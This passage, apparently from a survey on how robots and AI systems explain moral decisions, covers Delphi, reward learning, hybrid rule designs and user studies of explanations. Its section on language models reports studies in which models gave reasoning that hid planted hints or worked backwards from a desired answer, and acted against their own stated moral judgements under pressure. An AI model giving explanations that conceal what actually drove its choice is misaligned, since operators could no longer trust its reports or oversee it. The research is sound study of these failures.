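Rules can also fail to distinguish between options that people would want to treat differently. The emergency landing rules treat a field with overhead power lines and an empty public road alike, because landing on either risks damage to property and breaks no other rule. But Dennis and Fisher note that there might be other aircraft on the ground in that field, and the rules as they describe them give no preference to the road. If the aircraft chose the field, it could not truthfully give a moral reason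 for preferring it, and it should tell the operator that the rules did not rank one above the other.

#### Explanations that grow long

The trolley problem has two options and a handful of facts, so its explanations fit into a sentence or two. Larger problems produce much longer explanations. The outcome principle compares complete final states. With 20 yes-or-no facts, the full reason for a verdict would include all 20 for each of the two states being compared, although most might be the same in both. Twenty facts also allow more than a million possible states, and the system has to find the best one the robot can reach.

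Complete logs grow even faster. Bremner and colleagues' ethical layer reconsiders its decision about once a second. Five options make ten pairs, and the full set of rules allows up to four comparisons for each pair. A complete log could therefore gain up to 40 comparisons a second, or 36,000 in a 15-minute mission, which no operator could read while the robot was moving.

Someone therefore has to decide what to leave out, and that choice can undo the benefit of computing the reasons faithfully. Facts that are the same under both options can usually be omitted. A second reason that would be sufficient on its own should stay, or the operator will think that removing the first one solves the problem. If there are too many reasons to display, the robot can at least show how many there are, as in "Forbidden for 6 reasons. Most serious: blocks the only exit." Arkin and colleagues' design for overrides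 suggests how the operator could get the rest. It starts with a short text about each violated constraint and lets her read further, down to the relevant law of war.

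## Explanations from learned and hybrid ethical designs

An operator who keeps asking a rule-based system for its reasons eventually reaches a rule that someone wrote. A bottom-up design may contain no such rule, because its makers supply examples or rewards and a training program adjusts the system until its output fits them.

### Learning verdicts from people's judgements

The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Delphi predicts how people would judge a situation. It answers "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues reported in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) that the public had sent Delphi more than four million queries. The team published its main account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), in *Nature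 Machine Intelligence*.

Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly by educated white Americans doing paid tasks online. Its training repeated three steps:

1. The model reads 16 situations and assigns a probability to every word that could come next in each answer.
2. The training program measures how far these probabilities are from the answers that people gave.
3. It changes the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, very slightly, so that people's answers become more probable.

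The model has about 11 billion weights, and the researchers trained it for up to 400,000 rounds, or 6.4 million readings, which is nearly four passes through the data. On situations it had not seen, Delphi matched people's judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the general language model GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. These figures measure agreement with people's judgements, which may be wrong.

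The three steps do not require the model to form a principle. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear is "it's wrong", on killing a bear to save a child "it's okay", and on killing a bear to please a child "it's wrong". This pattern could come from a rule that permits killing an animal to save a human life, or from a tendency to approve of sentences that contain the word "save". An operator cannot tell which from the weights, because each one contributes to a vast number of unrelated verdicts. The training data pair situations with verdicts, so they would not have taught Delphi to give reasons. At most, the wording of a verdict hints at a reason, as when Delphi calls throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude".

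Some of Delphi's verdicts need an explanation. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi judged spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 okay, $15 million also okay, and $15 billion wasteful. There might be a limit somewhere between the last two sums, or such sums might be too rare in the data for the answers to mean anything. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) criticised the whole approach of automating ethical decisions with models that accept any text and return a moral judgement. One danger of accepting any text is that the system doesn't indicate when a question lies outside what its examples cover.

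Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's verdict was negative for 1.3% of them, but for only 0.2% when the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right". Delphi may have treated the first wording as a description of the world, in which poor people often cannot exercise their rights. Someone who saw only a negative verdict would not know whether it meant that a group should not have the right or that others deny it to them.

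The researchers selected 78,131 queries from the public website, paid people to correct the answers, and trained an improved version on the corrections, because they could not fix the problem by deleting a bad rule. Disagreement with the first set of statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

#### What users thought of bare verdicts

In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot* (2023), participants questioned Delphi to judge whether it was morally competent and trustworthy. It appeared as either a humanlike robot or a web page. Participants rated both versions highly for moral competence, perceived morality and trustworthiness. But they found Delphi's competence lacking because it could not justify its judgements, and they had little intention of relying on such an agent.

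This fits the idea that people want reasons from a moral adviser, even when they like its answers. But neither version of Delphi gave reasons, so the study does not show that justifications would have made participants more willing to rely on it. Participants may have preferred to make their own moral decisions. They were also examining the system, whereas an operator has a task to finish and must answer for the result.

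### Learning conduct from rewards

Delphi only issues verdicts. A robot that has to act can learn through *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for what follows. It keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring, and after every move it corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best estimate for the next position − old estimate).

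The number *α* sets how fast the robot learns, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the old estimate for an action is 5, the action brings no immediate reward, and the best estimate for the next position is 20. With *α* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.9, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 20 − 5) = 6.3. After many thousands of corrections, the estimates become accurate enough for the robot to pick the action with the highest estimate.

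*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* uses the example of a robot that delivers a package across a river and may find someone drowning. Suppose its designers set the reward at 10 for a delivery and 20 for a rescue. The delivery point is four moves away. The drowning person is two moves away, and delivering the package after a rescue takes six more moves. With *γ* = 0.9, the robot's estimates would be:

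- rescue first: 20 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.9⁸ = 16.2 + 4.3 = 20.5
- deliver only: 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.6

The robot rescues the person and can truthfully report that one option was worth 20.5 and the other 6.6. An operator couldn't tell from these numbers that there was a duty to rescue, or even that a life was at stake. If the designers had kept separate estimates for moral and practical rewards, the robot could at least report that 16.2 of the 20.5 came from the rescue.

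People wrote the rewards down, so anyone who read the design documents could see that a life counts as much as two packages. If the robot had three packages to deliver within four moves and got no reward for late ones, delivering them would be worth 19.7 and the rescue 16.2, so it would let the person drown. An explanation based on the rewards could warn an operator of this.

However, the trained robot may not act on the values that the rewards reflect. If everyone who fell into the water during training fell in beside the bridge, a robot that had learned only to check that spot would collect as much reward as one that looked for drowning people. Both robots would have been trained with the same reward scheme, but only the second would help someone who fell in further down the river.

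### What explanations added afterwards can say

Engineers can still study a trained system from outside and construct an explanation of its output. One method is to calculate feature contributions, as in the firefighting experiment. A similar analysis of Delphi would show that the words "to save a child" changed its verdict on killing a bear from wrong to okay. That explanation would be true and useful, but it wouldn't show that the purpose of the killing *ought* to matter, or which norm makes it matter.

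An engineer could narrow down the possibilities by also asking about killing a bear to save a dog, or to save money. If only saving the child changes the verdict, the word "save" is probably not responsible. Such tests are good at exposing influences that nobody would defend, as when replacing "rich people" with "poor people" changes a verdict about rights. They are less good at confirming that a system follows a respectable principle, because many principles fit any short list of cases.

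Engineers can also train a second, simpler model to imitate the first and then show the operator the simpler model's rules. However, the simpler model may fail to match the first on the most serious choices. If 10 of a robot's 1,000 choices are serious, a model that matches the robot on all the others but on none of those 10 is still 99% accurate. An operator should therefore ask how often the simpler model matches the robot on serious choices.

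Neither method produces a justification, because someone still has to supply the norm. A person who saw Delphi's verdict on the meatball could add that throwing food shows disrespect to the cook. That may well be why people disapprove, but it may have nothing to do with how Delphi reached its answer.

### Language models that state their reasons

Large language models can write out moral reasons in fluent prose, but this may not solve this problem. They produce these reasons the same way they produce the rest of their text, by choosing one likely word after another. Many also write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. The chain of thought can influence the answer because the model takes it into account, but other influences may never appear in it.

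Researchers test for such influences by deliberately introducing one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early test in which experimenters biased the order of the answers to multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured answer but never mentioned the order in their reasoning. In another case, a model received a hint that the answer to a calculation was 4. An analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen the intermediate figure 0.8 because it led to 4, although its written reasoning looked like ordinary arithmetic.

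Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran tests of this kind on newer systems in 2025. When a planted hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. One hint raised an ethical issue because it presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access to a computer system. Claude mentioned this hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Developers have since replaced both models, so the figures do not describe current ones.

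*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* also cites a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that such tests can overstate the problem. A model that leaves out a hint may still report other steps that did affect its answer, which would make its stated reasoning incomplete but not false. But an omission can matter as much to an operator as a falsehood. If a triage assistant ranked two patients partly by the order of their files but listed only sound medical reasons, the doctor would have no cause to check the ranking.

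#### Tests on moral questions

Moral verdicts are open to similar influences. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effect of the words "yes" and "no", the effect of their order, and a preference for one verdict however the question is worded. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, showed the largest ordinary yes-or-no bias in the comparison. About three quarters of that bias came from the words and the rest from the order. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had the strongest preference for affirmative verdicts of all the models, but it would have passed a check that balanced only the words and the order. None of these influences is a moral reason, so a model that listed only moral reasons would leave them out.

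Longer reasoning does not reliably remove this instability. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on 1,200 cases and examined 9,831 passages of reasoning from the three whose reasoning is visible. When the researchers made superficial changes to a case, one of these models, QwQ-32B, reversed 26.9% of its verdicts, while the other models reversed between 12.9% and 21.2%. QwQ-32B's reasoning often changed direction with phrases like "but wait", which made it look careful but did not make its verdicts more consistent.

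The principles that models cite also change more easily than their verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the answers of five model families with and without reasoning, and asked each model to name the ethical framework it had used. Reasoning changed 9% of verdicts for Qwen3.5-397B, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for the Claude and Gemini models. The named framework changed more often than the verdict in all five families. For GPT-5.5 it changed in 11% of cases, so in at least 5% of cases the model gave the same verdict but named a different framework.

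The named frameworks may still have been accurate, since two principles can support the same act, and a person might also cite duty one day and consequences the next. Chance also explains some of the changes, because each case had only three answers per mode. But an operator wants to know the principle mainly to predict what the system will do next, and a principle that changes while the verdict stays the same is a poor guide to that.

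A model's justifications can also fail to match its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' answers on a scale of moral development that ranks appeals to general principles above appeals to punishment or self-interest. Some models gave high-ranking justifications for low-ranking choices. The models' scores were also nearly identical across six quite different dilemmas, whereas people's moral reasoning varies more with the case. This suggests that the models had learned a style of moral argument, although a person with one firm principle might score similarly.

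In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested how often models act against their own stated moral judgement. He wrote 248 scenarios with five kinds of pressure to do wrong, and paired each with a version without pressure. OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes took actions they had judged to be wrong. The test detected no such gap between judgement and action in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, at least when they answered without reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to the training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. If he is right, developers can reduce the gap. All five models are openly available, and most are far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

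#### Better arguments and better reasons

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for arguing well. After training, the model reached verdicts more readily and changed them less when the experimenters reordered the material. But it accepted the user's framing of a situation more often, and it became worse at identifying the morals of fables. It could also argue for any of five ethical frameworks in the same confident tone. The researchers, who did not release the model, therefore warned that the method could produce persuasive rationalisations for a verdict chosen in advance.

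Asking a system to explain a decision can change the decision. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which tested 14 language models on 27 moral dilemmas, concluded that the wording of the prompt and the requirement to explain often affected behaviour more than the model's architecture did. A robot that normally gives no reasons might therefore choose differently when its operator asks for them. An operator who reviewed only the explained decisions would then get a misleading picture of the rest. Designers can avoid this by having the system write its reasons for every decision and show them only on request.

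They can also test each stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. Suppose a language model controls the firefighting robot and reports that it will evacuate the man first because the exit is clear. The software could rerun the decision with the exit blocked. If the robot would still evacuate him first, the clear exit probably did not determine its choice. A change of plan would support the stated reason but not prove it complete, because the model may have omitted other influences. The robot could run such checks in the background and flag reasons that fail.

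### Hybrid designs that keep reasons readable

A hybrid design can learn from examples and still store at least part of what it has learned in a form people can read.

#### Rules learned from ethicists

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a program called MedEthEx that learned a written principle from ethicists' judgements. It dealt with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program described each option by how far it satisfied or violated the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good.

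The Andersons gave the program the right answers to four of the 18 possible cases of this kind, and it searched for a logical rule that fitted them. According to the rule it found, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or mean losing a great deal of benefit. The rule also gave the answers that ethicists agreed on in the other 14 cases.

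The program learned this rule from four examples, and a nurse can read it, apply it and argue with it. Four examples were enough because the Andersons had already decided which duties mattered and how to measure them. Delphi's makers did not list duties in advance, which is partly why Delphi can respond to almost any sentence while MedEthEx could handle only one kind of dilemma.

#### Adding written principles to Delphi

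Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version of Delphi to make its judgements easier to trace. It works in four steps:

1. The system rephrases the situation and splits it into parts.
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and each part. It also applies written rules based on ten principles, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert.
3. It links any verdicts that logically conflict.
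4. A solver works out which verdicts to discard so that the rest conflict as little as possible, and derives a final judgement.

For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi gives a positive verdict on achieving a greater good but a negative one on mass genocide, and the rule against killing also gives a negative verdict. The solver's overall judgement is negative, and a user can see which verdicts it used and which it rejected. If the judgement is wrong, the makers can correct a particular rule.

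The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than plain Delphi on difficult queries from the public website, and 2% less accurate on the ordinary test. Its explanations accurately describe how the solver combined the verdicts, but they don't explain the verdicts themselves, such as Delphi's approval of "achieving a greater good". The written principles also depend on another learned model, which supplies likely causes and effects of an act. If that model's output omits a death, the rule against killing may never be applied.

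#### Learning reasons and being bound by them

The learning agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis, keeps its moral reasons separate from its skills. In the thesis's example, the agent has to deliver its package over a narrow bridge. People may stand in its way, and others may have fallen into the river. At first it may know nothing about drowning, so it carries on with its delivery. A *moral judge*, for instance a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells it that someone in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue. The agent adds a rule:

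person in water → duty to rescue.

The agent can learn that a drowning person creates a duty to rescue them, and that a person on the bridge creates a duty not to push them off. Both are *default rules*, which apply unless a more important rule overrides them. If someone is drowning and someone else blocks the bridge, the agent may be unable to fulfil both duties. The judge's feedback on such cases teaches it which duty has priority.

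Once the agent has worked out its duties, separate components make it comply with them. A component called a shield can enforce the duty not to push people by ruling out any move that would violate it. The duty to rescue calls for a series of actions, so the agent uses a neural network trained with rewards to reach a drowning person. The rules, not the network, determine whether the agent attempts a rescue.

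Unlike Delphi's examples, which contain only a situation and a verdict, the judge's correction also identifies the fact that was the reason for the verdict. The agent can therefore explain its goal faithfully, for example by reporting "turning back because a person is in the water, and rescue has priority over delivery". This report does not explain every movement, because the neural network chooses the route.

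A reason that operators can read can still be a bad reason. The thesis considers an agent that ranks rescue above not pushing, and therefore pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. It calls this reasoning arguably sound, but many people would be appalled. An operator who could read the ranking before the mission would have a chance to object. With a purely reward-trained robot, she might learn of this priority only after the robot had pushed someone.

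The rules also neglect consequences and their likelihood, as the thesis acknowledges. The duty to rescue would therefore have the same priority whether the drowning person had a good chance of survival or almost none.

The evidence so far comes from early experiments in simulated bridge worlds, where the agent could learn its reasons from corrections and then act on them. The moral judge was a program with written rules, so the agent was recovering principles that somebody had already stated. Real stakeholders would sometimes contradict each other or disagree about which fact was the reason, and the agent would then need a way to decide whose correction to accept.

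### Form and origin

Where a system's values came from is separate from the form in which the system stores them. The common claim that top-down designs are explainable and bottom-up designs are opaque conflates the two, so it fits Delphi and the ethical governor for armed drones but not other designs.

| Design | Origin of the values | Form | What the system can truthfully report |
|---|---|---|---|
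| Ethical governor | Written by people | Logical constraints | The constraint that blocked an attack |
| Language model trained to follow a written code | Written by people | Billions of weights | Its answer, with reasons that may or may not have produced it |
| Firefighting formula | Learned from 54 raters | A starting value and four weights | How much each fact added to the score |
| MedEthEx | Learned from ethicists' verdicts | A logical rule | The duties that decided the case |
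| Reason-based agent | Learned from a judge's corrections | Ranked rules | The fact and the priority behind its goal |
| Delphi | Learned from 1.7 million judgements | Billions of weights | Its verdict |

OpenAI's Model Spec shows why written values are not enough to explain a model's decisions. The document describes in plain English what OpenAI wants its models to do, which helps users understand the developer's intention. But a model trained to follow it stores the result in its weights, so users cannot tell from the document whether the model broke an instruction or followed it for some unrelated reason.

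Like Delphi, the firefighting formula was derived from data, but an operator could recalculate its score by hand and see exactly what would change it. If all that matters is whether a system can report truthfully what produced its output, its form matters more than whether it was learned from data.

The origin matters more when the operator wants a justification. The formula adds 1.73 when nobody has found the source of the fire, but no one person chose that figure. It is a statistical summary of what 54 people thought, perhaps for 54 different reasons. If a fire officer had set the weight, the operator could ask him to defend it. Jiang and colleagues argue that learning from many people has the advantage that researchers impose fewer of their own values, but it also leaves no single author who can explain the weight.

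Asking the author only helps if he had a good reason, and designers sometimes pick values without much thought, as happened with the smart home that would not turn on its lights. The people who supply examples could also record their reasons. If the 54 raters had each noted why an unknown source made the decision more serious, the robot could have passed on their most common reason along with the 1.73. It would have had to present this as the raters' reason, since the formula used only their ratings.

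Size also affects how easily an operator can follow a system, whether its rules were learned or written by hand. An operator can understand a regression with four weights, but one with 4,000 would be almost as hard to follow as a neural network, even with every weight labeled. The same is true of thousands of written rules with exceptions. A small learned formula may therefore be easier to explain than a large rulebook.

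A small, readable form covers less. A designer could make up for this by using a language model to detect unusual facts, such as a child calling for help, and keeping the decision to hand over in a short list of readable rules. The robot could then report "handing over because there may be a child in the next room", and the operator would know that the rule is reliable but the child may not be there.

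## Whether explanations improve operators' understanding

An explanation can be faithful and easy to read and still not help an operator work with the system. Only experiments can show whether it helps, but they are rare. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of studies on explainable AI test how well explanations work for people. The results of the few experiments with robots and triage agents seem to conflict, partly because researchers use "understanding" to mean several different things.

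### Feeling, knowing, predicting and intervening

Researchers can most easily measure whether people *feel* that they understand a system. They ask how strongly people agree with a statement such as "I understand how the robot makes decisions." This takes seconds, but people can agree and be wrong. An operator may be certain that a rescue robot goes to the most badly injured person first when it actually goes to the nearest.

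To test whether people can predict a system, researchers describe a new situation and ask what the system will do, as Krarup and colleagues did with the man on the bridge. The score means little until they compare it with the score from guessing. If a robot evacuates people first in 80% of fires, someone who always answers "evacuate" will be right 80% of the time without understanding the robot. A good test therefore includes plenty of cases where the robot acts unusually.

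Researchers can also pause a simulation to test what people *know* about the system they are working with, for instance by asking which rooms the robot has searched.

An operator's understanding matters most when she has to intervene correctly. Once someone has decided which interventions were correct, the hit rate measures how often she takes back a choice that the robot wrongly kept for itself. But the hit rate depends on more than understanding, because an operator may know exactly what the robot is about to do wrong and be too busy to stop it.

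### Answering a chain of questions

In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) designed a robot that answers questions about its rules. In their example, it shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford only one, so it faces a minor moral choice about whether to violate the shopkeeper's rights by stealing the other.

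The robot has two rules, written in a formal logic. It must not leave the shop with anything it has not bought, and it must leave with everything its owner wants. The robot counts one violation for each object that breaks a rule. Buying the glasses and leaving the watch breaks the second rule once, while buying the watch and stealing the glasses breaks the first rule once. The designers gave the rule against stealing a higher priority, so no number of satisfied wishes can make up for one theft, and the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

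When someone asks why it did this, the system looks for a course of action in which it would have done otherwise, and compares the two. There are four possible results:

- **The question contains a mistake.** If someone asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
- **There was no alternative.** If someone asks why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
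- **The alternative was equally good.** If someone asks why it bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided this without breaking more important rules.
- **The alternative was worse.** If someone asks why it didn't leave with everything, it replies that it could have, but only by breaking more important rules.

The person can then ask how the robot would have left with everything, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. The robot answers that it would have bought the watch and taken the glasses without paying, and that this is worse than leaving without the watch. The explanations end with that priority, which the designers set.

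The system also assumes that the robot always follows its rules as well as possible and correctly predicts the effect of every action. Its explanations therefore never include the possibility that the alternative was better, which an operator would most need to hear about after a mistake.

#### What readers of the answers reported

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the answers by having 89 people on the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk read five written conversations with the robot. Each participant saw one of three versions. The first contained the system's real answers. The second contained vague sentences the researchers had written by hand, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules." The third had the same content as the real answers but left the rules in barely translated logic, such as "always not leave the store and holding the glasses".

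After each conversation, participants rated their agreement with three statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree": that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it makes decisions, and that they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way.

People who read the real answers rated both kinds of understanding higher than people who read either of the other versions (*p* ≤ 0.001 for all comparisons). The version they read accounted for about a quarter of the variation in these ratings. The effect on trust was smaller. Trust was significantly higher with the real answers than with the barely translated logic, but the difference between the real answers and the vague sentences narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.060). The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the prediction about trust as confirmed for both comparisons.

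Unsurprisingly, people found plain English more helpful than garbled logic or near-empty sentences. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment does not show how much an explanation helps compared with none. It also measured only whether people felt they understood.

A test of whether people could predict the robot's choices would have been easy to add. Suppose the owner wants ten things and the robot has no money. Because of its priorities, the robot would leave with nothing, and someone who understood those priorities would predict this. Someone who thought the robot weighed the owner's wishes against the wrong of stealing might expect it to steal if the owner wanted enough things. Yet both people could honestly agree that they understand how the robot makes decisions.

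### Goals, beliefs and preferences

Kasenberg and colleagues compared long answers with bad ones. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared long answers with short ones and with no explanation. Designers build BDI software agents around the concepts of belief, desire and intention. They draw up a tree with a goal at the top, ways of reaching it on the branches, and single actions at the ends. Many branches have conditions.

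In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee in Ann's office if she is there, or buy good but expensive coffee in a shop if it has money. The agent takes its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it took its own card, a program works its way up the tree from that action and collects three kinds of reasons:

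- *goals*: the agent wanted kitchen coffee;
- *beliefs*: it had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office;
- *preferences*: it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

That makes six reasons. But if the person asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program keeps only the reasons relevant to that choice, which are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. Ann's absence and the price of shop coffee are irrelevant because both cards lead to the same kitchen. The program also leaves out what made the agent's earlier actions possible, on the assumption that the person would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising.

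People often don't name an alternative action. The program then finds every action the agent could have taken instead and keeps each reason that helps rule out at least one of them. This is safer but makes the answer longer.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to test how much naming an alternative shortens an explanation. The typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation contained more than about ten reasons, so the method could keep explanations short even for complicated agents.

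#### Short answers, long answers and none

Winikoff then tested the explanations in an online survey. He excluded 30 of the 161 respondents for failing attention checks and 27 for giving inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none.

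None of the six scenarios was about a moral dilemma. In the closest one, a drone agrees to guide a rescuer but flies off to charge its low battery. This could put someone at risk, but neither explanation mentions the rescuer. The results therefore may not apply to explanations of morally significant choices.

Contrastive explanations did somewhat better than full ones. People who read them trusted both machines more, and in two of the pancake scenarios they were more confident that the robot had done the right thing. They felt they understood the system better in only one of six scenarios (*p* = 0.041). Even if the explanations made no difference, six independent tests would have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result, so the evidence that contrastive explanations improved even felt understanding is weak.

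When participants saw both explanations side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one of the latter, the robot's contrastive explanation for flipping a pancake with a spatula was "because I have a spatula". This explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air, but Winikoff suggests that readers may not have had that alternative in mind. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would need to know that the first side was done, which only the full explanation included. The contrastive explanation for the drone with the low battery seems to have had the same problem. It left out the battery and explained only that the drone flew to the charging station because it wasn't there yet.

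In Winikoff's study, explanations had no clear benefit over no explanation. In the spatula and low-battery scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none (*p* = 0.010 and 0.012). These groups did not reliably differ in the other four scenarios, and people who read contrastive explanations did not reliably differ from those who read none in any scenario. Winikoff did not ask the group without explanations how well they understood the system, so the study cannot show whether explanations improved understanding.

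Winikoff suspects that the full explanations, though accurate, lowered people's confidence because they were too long or complicated. He also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made users of a health app for children with diabetes less likely to follow its recommendations. The researchers speculated that the app had told people things they already knew. The pancake robot did this too. When it fetched ingredients from the cupboard, it said, among other things, that it had not collected the ingredients, had not collected everything it needed, and wanted to collect everything it needed.

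The wording may also have caused some of the difference between full and contrastive explanations. In two of the drone scenarios, the drone's task is to deliver supplies, but the full explanation, as printed in the paper, says the task is to *guide* the rescuer. The contrastive versions do not contain this error. Readers who noticed it had good reason to trust the drone less.

A good explanation should lower people's confidence in a machine that has made a mistake. In all six of Winikoff's scenarios the machine acts sensibly, so they can't show whether explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones. A driving study he cites, by Omeiza and colleagues (2021), comes closer to testing this. People who received contrastive explanations from an automated vehicle did not understand it reliably better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were better at assigning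 accountability for a collision or near miss. An operator who has to answer for a moral choice may need that ability more than a general sense of understanding.

### Explanations that nobody has time to read

Winikoff's participants could read at their own pace, but in the simulated triage of van der Waa and colleagues, patients got worse while they waited. The study had only seven participants, all health professionals. Four had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each participant worked alone first, then with an agent that gave advice, then with one that shared the patients with them, and finally with one that decided everything. The order was the same for everyone, though a technical fault prevented one person from trying the shared arrangement. The participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them after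 each round.

Participants made moral choices in a simulation whose realism they rated at about 76 out of 100, but they hardly used the explanations. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read". Another, who was watching the agent decide by itself, said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. Two kept the agent's division of patients without reading its reasons, because checking took too long.

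All the participants later called the explanations useful, but their average rating for usefulness after the round with advice was 3.4 out of 5, not far above neutral. When the agent made all the decisions, everyone felt they learned more from watching it than from reading its explanations.

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest two causes, time pressure and too much trust in the agent. One participant ignored the explanations because he thought the agent represented other doctors, and another remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best." The advice actually came from the choices of ten laypeople. The participants may have got the wrong idea from their instructions, but they relied on it. Many of them changed their decision when the advice differed from their own opinion.

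Designers often add explanations to prevent excessive trust, but an operator who trusts the agent too much has no reason to open them. Participants most often asked for an explanation when the agent disagreed with them. This is a sensible way to save time, but it misses cases in which the agent and the operator make the same mistake.

The professionals did value seeing each patient's chance of survival under each kind of care. The advising agent showed these figures, and five participants missed having them when the next agent didn't provide them. These participants regarded the figures as an explanation, although the agent had not presented them as one. The figures were much quicker to read than a paragraph and bore directly on the decision.

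#### Control that takes effect later

Participants also felt less in control when the effects of their choices came late. None felt that stating their priorities in a questionnaire beforehand gave them control, though some noticed the agent following their answers. They felt more in control when they could take a patient back from the agent and see the effect at once.

The researchers propose that an agent should explain the consequences of such settings in advance, for example by simulating how it would behave. If a doctor gave priority to patients with children, the agent could show her a case in which a childless patient would lose the last bed. She could then change the setting before it affected anyone. The preview would also let her check her predictions about the agent, so it might improve her understanding more than an explanation given after the agent had acted.

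The study had seven participants, no comparison group and a fixed order of rounds, so it can suggest causes but not establish them. It also did not test understanding directly. One participant said he understood why the agent had kept certain patients for itself, and that its decisions were based on his answers. He may have been right, but nobody tested this by asking him to predict what the agent would do with the next patient.

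### Status reports and reasons

Verhagen's dissertation includes an experiment that measured both what people knew about a robot and how well they felt they understood it. Each of 72 participants worked online with a simulated robot, RescueBot, to find eight victims and carry them to safety within ten minutes. The task prescribed the order of rescue, so participants did not have to make the moral choice of whom to save first.

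Each participant worked with one of four versions of the robot:

- The *silent* robot sent a message only when it needed help.
- The *transparent* robot reported what it had found and what it was doing, for example that it was moving to a certain area.
- The *explainable* robot added the reason, for example that this was the closest area nobody had searched.
- The *adaptive* robot gave most reasons only once, and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes.

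Everyone did two missions. In one, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and hardly needed each other. In the other, they shared all eight victims, and the robot needed help with carrying critically injured adults and identifying children. Verhagen paused each mission twice to ask eight questions about the robot. The average share of correct answers was:

| Version of the robot | Separate work | Shared work |
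|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

Nearly all the questions had five possible answers, so guessing would get about 20% right. During separate work, people with the silent robot apparently knew almost nothing about what it was doing, and people with any of the other three versions gave reliably better answers. During shared work, only people with the explainable robot did reliably better than those with the silent one.

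The clearest gain came from telling people what the robot was doing. Adding the reasons may have helped a little more, but the difference between the explainable and the transparent robot was not reliable in either mission, and the experiment, with 18 people per version, was too small to settle the question. It therefore does not show that reasons matter most when people depend on the robot.

Felt understanding followed the same pattern. It was lowest with the silent robot, and there was no reliable difference between the other three. Each participant gave this rating only once, but the average ranks in the published analysis fit 144 ratings, so the analysis seems to have counted everyone twice. Correcting this would roughly halve the test statistic, but the overall difference would still be highly significant.

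Most of the questions tested whether people had kept track of where the robot was, what it had found and which areas it had searched. A status report gives this information directly, so people could answer correctly without knowing how the robot chose where to search. Only one question, in the separate mission, was about what the robot would do next.

The questions also changed between the missions. During shared work, two were about which victims the robot could not carry or identify, and even the silent robot revealed this when it asked for help. Easier questions could therefore explain part of the rise from 18% to 56%. Verhagen thinks people also pay more attention to a robot they depend on, which seems likely.

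#### What people did with the information

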